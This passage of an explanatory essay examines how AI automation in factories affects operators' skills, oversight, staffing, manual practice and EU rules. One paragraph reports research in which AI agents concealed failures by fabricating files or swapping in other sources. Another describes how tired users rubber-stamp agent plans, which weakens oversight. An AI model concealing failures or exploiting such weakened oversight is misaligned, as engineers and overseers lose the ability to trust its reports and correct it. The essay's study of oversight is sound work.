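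AI could help such a newcomer a good deal. The article describes a hypothetical production line whose yield suddenly falls. An AI system trained on the plant's drawings and years of data finds within minutes that the fall began after a slight temperature drift at an earlier station. It recommends an adjustment and a way to verify it on the equipment. Computers are good at searching thousands of records for something that changed just before a fault, which people do slowly.

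Good, who has worked in manufacturing for nearly 40 years, says that AI has shrunk the gap between veterans like him and people with five years' experience. "It can outthink me," he told NPR. His judgement carries some weight, since he has seen many plants and has little reason to belittle his own expertise, but it is one manager's impression of his own company's system.

Wolfspeed is trying to preserve the veterans' knowledge. It built its agent from engineers' past conversations, maintenance records and years of operating data, so that an engineer with a broken machine can find what worked last time. This should help most with rare faults that have a known remedy, though Snowflake's article gives no measurements of repair times. The agent also lacks any fix that engineers didn't record, and the colleague who wiped the slippery conveyor with a wet sponge probably didn't record it.

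Workers can perform better with AI without learning from it. A newcomer may diagnose faults as fast as a veteran while using an AI system, but be unable to diagnose them without it. The operator on the Finnish night shift, by contrast, learned by ruling out wrong explanations. If an AI system had immediately traced the fault to the robot's program, it would have prevented nearly six hours of intermittent trouble. The operator would have learned the remedy, but perhaps not how to find it.

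The effect on learning probably depends on how people use the system. An engineer who writes down a probable cause before reading the AI's answer gets practice and feedback on every fault, which is more than the old arrangement offered when faults were rare, but an engineer who only reads the answer gets neither. A firm could tell which is happening by testing newcomers without AI every few months, but no published factory study appears to have done this.

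The loss of entry-level jobs may also leave fewer people able to become experts. Snowflake surveyed 2,050 business leaders, 288 of them in industry, and reports that 62 per cent of the industrial jobs that disappeared were at entry level. Entry-level workers would become the next veterans partly by handling the routine work that AI is taking over, though Snowflake presents the finding as good news for experienced staff. The figure is only a rough indication, because Snowflake sells AI software and relied on managers' reports.

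### The argument that AI agents push people out of the loop

Endsley updated Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She argues that the original warnings still hold and that AI adds difficulties of its own. People find it hard to understand what an AI system is doing, to see its limitations and biases, and to judge how reliable it is. She bases her argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and she discusses AI in general rather than factories.

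Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim about AI agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them. They also keep asking for permission, and users who have approved many requests stop reading closely. As agents do more of the work, users get less practice at the thinking needed to judge it, so they become worse at catching important errors.

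Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, or treat approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval still more likely. They present this loop as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a working system.

Mitchell and colleagues support the rest of their argument mainly with evidence from software development, writing and conversations with chatbots, and they cite no study of a factory. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an AI system. These results make the argument plausible for office work, but brain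 activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can supervise a machine.

Some parts of the argument apply to factories better than others. An engineer who approves a remedy for each of 80 events a day, from a system that is right 99% of the time, would see fewer than one wrong recommendation a day on average. The engineer would then be as likely to approve remedies without reading them as an operator is to silence an alarm that is nearly always false. The feedback loop is less of a threat at Yokkaichi, because the program learned from the behaviour of a simulated column and not from operators' approval. A production planner trained on which plans people accept would be vulnerable to the loop, but Siemens doesn't describe how its planner learns.

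Factories can also check some of an AI's decisions by measurement, which essay writers cannot do. An instrument can show whether a film is too thick, however persuasive the AI's explanation was. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can anchor the person who reads them. Factories therefore have good reason to rely on independent measurements wherever they can. The availability of measurements also suggests that the argument applies least to fast, well-measured processes and most to planning, diagnosis and maintenance, where results come late or nobody checks them.

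Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files or replacing sources they could not obtain with others. An engineer called to a stopped machine therefore needs a record that the agent cannot alter, such as the raw log from the equipment.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The operators at Yokkaichi did adapt to a program that acts, and they are now comfortable leaving it alone. Their comfort could mean that they have learned what the program does well and would recognise a bad valve movement, or that they have stopped looking. An observer could not tell which as long as the column stays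 steady.

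## Designing the engineer's job: practice, staffing and safe stopping

Employers can test whether operators like those at Yokkaichi could still run the process by hand by having them do it. Remedies for the weaknesses Bainbridge described include regular time at the controls, drills, automation that makes its own failures obvious, and equipment that stops safely so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. All of these cost money or reduce output, and none helps much if the engineer is busy elsewhere when called.

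### Time at the controls

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would give them regular practice, and for a while afterwards they would know what the process was doing. She expected some plants to find the idea laughable, and said they must then provide simulator practice.

Long, occasional spells of manual control suit a slow process better than short, frequent ones. Operating by hand gives up roughly what the automation was saving. Yokogawa reported that its program used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, so manual control uses about two-thirds more. If operators took over for half an hour in every eight-hour shift, steam use would rise by about 4 per cent. They would get little practice, because they used to adjust the valves only every 15 minutes and would make about two adjustments. Running one whole shift in 20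 by hand would use about 3 per cent more steam and give them 32 adjustments in a row, so they could see the results of their own changes. With five crews, each would get a turn about once a month.

Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite US rules under which a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

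The evidence behind such rules is mostly observational. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience. Pilots who fly by hand more often may also be more motivated or more able, so we can't tell from the study how much the practice itself contributed. Regulators also need to know how much practice people get. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often they did. Factories should be able to track manual practice more easily, because most control systems log every switch to manual.

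Running a process by hand in normal conditions doesn't give operators practice with rare faults. For an engineer, the equivalent of hand control is diagnosing some exceptions without the software's help. If engineers diagnosed one exception in ten before looking at the software's answer, the firm would lose about a tenth of the time the software saves.

### Drills and hidden tests

Drills can cover faults that a crew would otherwise meet once in five years. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can train people to recognise some faults, but faults that appear as changes over time require a simulator that shows those changes.

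A factory with a digital twin has much of what it needs to run drills. However, a twin reproduces only what its builders know about the plant. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers may not know how a plant would behave in a fault they can foresee but have never seen. She concluded that training should teach general strategies and include events the trainees don't expect.

Rehearsing faults takes little time. If a plant has 20 rare faults worth rehearsing and each person practises each one for half an hour twice a year, that takes 20 hours per person, or a little over 1 per cent of a 1,700-hour working year. A crew that meets a given fault every five years would then rehearse it ten times between real occurrences. Even a single refresher roughly halved the mistakes that students in Frank and Kluge's study made a week later. Writing realistic scenarios and covering for staff while they practise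 probably cost more than the practice hours.

People in a drill know that something is about to happen, so drills don't show what they notice on an ordinary day. To measure that, Gan and Gan recommend *seeded errors*, known errors planted among cases already checked. A factory could put marked faulty parts on an inspection line, or give an engineer an old, solved exception with a wrong diagnosis attached. A few seeded cases, in a programme staff know about, should damage trust less than the frequent artificial failures Bainbridge warned against, though they would probably do some harm.

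Small tests can miss a large decline in an inspector's ability to detect faults. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 good parts measures sensitivity, d′, with a standard error of about 0.25, so two test results must differ by about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. An inspector who catches 85 per cent of faults and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good parts could drop to catching about 63 per cent before the tests clearly showed the decline. A firm would therefore have to pool results from several inspectors or test each one on many more parts.

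### Automation that shows its reasons and its failures

An operator who takes over from the automation needs to know what it changed, which readings it relied on and what it was about to do. A display can show all three, which would plausibly help, but explanations also have drawbacks. Bainbridge argued that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who have worked out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She also speculated that operators might learn less about a process from a display clear enough to absorb without effort.

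Operators also need some information that does not pass through the software. Bainbridge endorsed a 1977 suggestion to show the main process readings on directly wired displays and the detail on software displays. In the simulated timber kiln, a second moisture sensor with its own alarm would have given people a chance to notice that the first was drifting.

Designers can help make an AI system's failures obvious, as Bainbridge advised, by having the system stop and call someone when two independent sensors disagree, when a reading is outside the range it was trained on, or when it is about to move a valve further than usual. The automated procedure in the nuclear experiment stopped in a similar way, and the crews coped about as well as they did by hand. But every such rule also causes some unnecessary production stops and more calls to the engineer.

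### Why a factory can stop and an aircraft cannot

Much of the research on taking over from automation comes from aviation. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as her example of a system that someone or something must keep stable because it cannot be shut down. If the autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to fly at once with whatever situation awareness they have. Many factories can go to a safe state and wait until a person has worked out what happened, so poor situation awareness causes a delay instead of an accident.

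Toyota made stopping part of ordinary work. An assembly worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves the workstation. Waiting doesn't harm a half-built car. Stopping also lets people study the defect close to its cause and keeps the same fault from reaching later cars. The lost output can be expensive, though. A stopped line costs GE Appliances $300 to $500 a minute.

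Other products spoil while they wait, and a stop button alone does not make their production safe. If a glass furnace cools, the molten glass sets and can damage the furnace. A reaction that gives off heat continues after the feed stops, so the vessel still needs cooling. Bare silicon wafers react with the air, which is one reason a long hold can make rework necessary.

Designers can often provide an intermediate state between full production and a complete stop. At Toledo, managers could have recirculated the crude tower's oil without new feed. The column at Yokkaichi can return to conventional control. A glass furnace can stay hot without producing, and a fab can store waiting wafers in nitrogen. Each of these options needs equipment or energy that adds nothing to production on most days, but it gives the engineer time to think.

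If even a few minutes are too long to wait, the plant has to act by itself. Bainbridge thought that thoroughly practised manual responses could help operators gain time when a failure develops somewhat more slowly. If the response takes more actions than a person can complete in time, she wanted the machine to do some of them and a highly practised operator to do the rest.

Automatic shutdown replaces a task that people do badly, taking over without notice, with restarting the plant, which they can prepare for. The crew usually knows about a start-up in advance, so they can rehearse it that morning.

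A plant should stop when the chance that a fault is real, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of stopping and *L* is the extra loss from running on with a real fault. Suppose stopping a packing line costs $1,000 and running on with a fault would spoil $50,000 of goods. The line should then stop if the chance of a real fault exceeds 2 per cent. An alarm that is real once in 100 times would not justify stopping, but it would if a second, independent check raised the chance of a real fault to about half. If stopping a furnace costs $500,000 and running on with a fault would lose $1 million, the threshold is 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why operators of furnaces and reactors tolerate doubtful signals that would stop an assembly line. Where running on could kill someone, the decision should not be based on money, and the threshold should be far lower.

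### How many lines one engineer can cover

The cost of a stop also depends on how long the line waits for an engineer. Suppose one engineer covers ten lines, each line has three exceptions in an eight-hour shift, and a repair takes 12 minutes on average. Thirty repairs take 360 of the shift's 480 minutes, so the engineer is busy 75 per cent of the time.

The wait can be long even though the engineer has two free hours, because exceptions sometimes arrive close together. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait under a few assumptions. Exceptions arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which most repairs are short and a few are very long. The engineer takes one exception at a time, in order, and leaves unfinished work to the next shift's engineer. Then

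mean wait = load / (1 − load) × mean repair time,

which is 0.75/0.25 × 12, or 36 minutes.

Suppose an AI system resolves 90 per cent of the exceptions immediately, and the other 10 per cent take 40 minutes each because they are harder. Three exceptions a shift reach the engineer and take 120 minutes, so the load is 25 per cent and the average wait is about 13 minutes. A manager who sees an engineer free for six hours out of eight will probably assign more lines. With 30 lines, the load returns to 75 per cent, but the wait rises to 120 minutes. The wait is longer than before at the same load because the formula multiplies the load factor by the repair time, which has more than tripled.

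The table also covers two engineers sharing the 30 lines. The last two columns assume that a line stands still from the exception until the repair is finished, and that the AI's own repairs take no time.

| Arrangement | Exceptions that reach an engineer per shift | Load on each engineer | Mean wait | Lines stopped at a typical moment | Stops longer than two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines, no AI, one engineer | 30 | 75% | 36 min | 30% | 8% |
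| 10 lines with AI, one engineer | 3 | 25% | 13 min | 3% | 11% |
| 30 lines with AI, one engineer | 9 | 75% | 120 min | 10% | 47% |
| 30 lines with AI, two engineers | 9 | 37.5% | 7 min | 3% | 7% |

Even when one engineer covers 30 lines, the AI system cuts the share of lines down at a typical moment from nearly a third to a tenth. For a factory that makes ovens, that may be all that matters. But almost half of the stops now last more than two hours. If a wafer lot spoils after two hours, a plant without AI loses one lot a shift for every four lines, and a plant with AI and one engineer per 30 lines loses one for every seven. Adding a second engineer would cut the loss to about one for every 47 lines.

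A second engineer saves about 1,020 minutes of stopped lines a shift and costs 480 minutes of pay. The firm gains if a minute of lost output on one line costs more than about half a minute of an engineer's pay, which must be true of most automated lines. Longer waits also make each stop more expensive. If a stopped line loses $20 a minute, an average stop costs $3,200 with one engineer and about $930 with two. In the packing-line example, having only one engineer would raise the chance of a real fault needed to justify a stop from about 2 to over 6 per cent. Understaffing therefore gives people a financial reason to keep lines running when a warning signal is doubtful.

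The formula overstates the waits somewhat, because a line that has already stopped can't produce another exception. If every repair took the same time, the waits in the single-engineer cases would halve. The formula understates the waits if exceptions cluster, as they do when one bad batch of material reaches several lines or a new software version causes the same error on every line.

Staffing also limits how cautious the automation can be. Suppose designers make the AI system in the plant with 30 lines and one engineer call for help sooner, so that it passes on 12 exceptions a shift instead of nine. Twelve repairs of 40 minutes fill the shift, and in the long run the queue grows without limit. The firm would be tempted to let the software guess instead of calling the engineer. With ten lines, the engineer could handle the extra calls and still have hours for drills, as long as a drill can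 stop when a call comes in.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan model what happens when an organisation loses an automated check that it usually relies on. They assume that a person's basic knowledge and trained skill and the automated checker each provide evidence, and that the squared d′ (sensitivity) values of these sources add up. Skill shrinks by a fixed proportion in each period unless practice or training replaces it, and new training takes time to work. The organisation knows this and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the full harm from missed errors.

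In the simulation, a better checker leaves people less able to work without it. The table assumes that the checker has worked for a long time before it fails, and that reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of good cases.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
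| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

By its own accounts, the organisation with the strongest checker is sensible not to add more skill. One more unit would raise its detection by about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works and by nearly 16 points when the checker fails, but failures are too uncommon in the simulation to justify it. Over a long period this organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, against 23.0 per cent.

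A plant that can't accept such a weak fallback can require enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure. This adds about 15 per cent to costs for the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing for the other two. The plant can also let false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent during a failure, in which case detection with the strongest checker starts at 50.6 per cent instead of 21.5.

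Training that begins when the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, an organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs. Gan and Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, but 10 per cent a month is close to the loss in accuracy that the 2025 meta-analysis of skill decay implies for skills with a physical component.

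The simulation's percentages depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose, none of which comes from a working organisation. Gan and Gan also assume that a person's evidence is independent of the checker's. If people need skill to interpret the checker's reports, a better checker could make skill more valuable and might reverse the result. They leave out loss of situation awareness and over-reliance, both of which would probably make the first hours of a failure worse. They propose a test in which teams receive a checker in random order and researchers measure the teams' unaided detection over time. A factory that introduces AI inspection line by line could run this test.

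Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no reserve of skill if it can safely delay the decision. An assembly line that can wait until the camera works again needs few people who can inspect as well as the camera. A furnace needs a larger reserve, or a second instrument.

### When to take back control

An engineer may also have to decide whether to leave an AI system in charge when it still works but they have doubts about it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an optimal control problem. In its model, either the AI system runs a project alone or a person directs the project with the AI's help. The supervisor chooses how much to check, how urgently to switch between the two and, while in charge, what to do.

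Yan and colleagues assume that errors come in clusters. Each error raises the rate of further errors, and the increase fades with time, a pattern that statisticians call a *Hawkes process*. In its simplest form the rate at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − s)),

where μ is the normal rate, the sum covers every earlier error at a time *s*, α is the jump after each error and β sets how fast it fades. Suppose an AI system normally makes one wrong diagnosis in ten days, and each one adds 0.2 a day to the rate, an increase that halves every two days. Just after an error the rate is three times normal, and four days later it is still one and a half times normal. An engineer has good reason to check the next few diagnoses closely and to relax if they are right.

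The evidence that errors cluster comes from software agents. Yan and colleagues studied records of coding sessions and of agents performing tasks with conflicting goals, and found that a model predicted new errors better when it included past ones. They call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors were provisional. In a factory, one faulty sensor could plausibly produce the same pattern by misleading several decisions in a row.

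The researchers then trained a program to decide when to switch control between the AI system and a person, in a simulation where checking reduces the spread of errors. The score, where higher is better, combined progress, operating cost, risk and a penalty for each handover. Starting with the AI in charge, the program scored −93.6, against −98.1 for never switching. Starting with a person in charge, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for never switching. A similar program without the fading record of past errors scored −97.2 when a person started in charge, which is worse than never switching.

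The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI system started in charge, a person had control for 46 per cent of the time at the standard strength of clustering, 74 per cent at 1.5 times that strength and 0.9 per cent at half that strength. Raising the fixed cost of a person from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut human control from 76 to 14 per cent of the time. A factory would therefore have to measure its own error patterns and costs before using such a program. Nobody has tested this one on a real process.

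Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly, so the program doesn't handle exceptions that go unflagged. They set how urgent a handover is but not exactly when it happens, and they leave emergencies to a separate, immediate override.

Their most doubtful assumption for a factory is that the person stays equally good at the job however rarely they do it. At 0.9 per cent of the time, a person would be in control for about four minutes of an eight-hour shift. If skill fades as Gan and Gan assume, the person's performance would gradually fall below the level used in the program. A plant using such a program would need to add practice time beyond what the program recommended.

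### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must enable overseers to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

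Most of the AI systems in the factories described so far would probably fall outside these rules. Under amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that a firm uses only for purposes such as optimising performance or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules would therefore not normally cover a production planner like the one at Erlangen, or a camera that looks for wrong gaskets. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace-safety rules, gives examples of AI that does affect safety in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), such as an anti-collision device or a vision system that detects people near a machine.

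Even for those examples, Article 14 will not apply directly. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, took machinery off the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in full. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The amendment printed in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* refers to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, but it does not mention Article 26. Article 26's duty to assign competent overseers therefore seems not to carry over, although general workplace-safety law still requires employers to train their staff.

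The Machinery Regulation, in the text that the European Union (2026) consolidated before these amendments, requires manufacturers to reduce the strain on operators as far as possible. The principles they must consider include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, a machine designed to change its own behaviour must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

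Most machinery must also have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, as a backup to other safeguards. The regulation exempts machinery where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so processes that are dangerous to halt may be exempt. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data are kept for a year. But the data are meant to let authorities check compliance, so a log could meet the rule and still be useless to an engineer called out at night.

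The dates differ according to the type of system:

| Date | What begins to apply | Example in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | New machines sold in the EU |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including employment | Software that evaluates workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products that it still regulates directly | An AI safety component in some pressure equipment |
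| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | A vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near |

The Machinery Regulation will reach many existing factories only as they replace equipment, because machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale. It mainly covers how manufacturers design machines. It does not require a minimum amount of practice, as the American rule does for reactor operators, or limit how many lines one engineer may cover.
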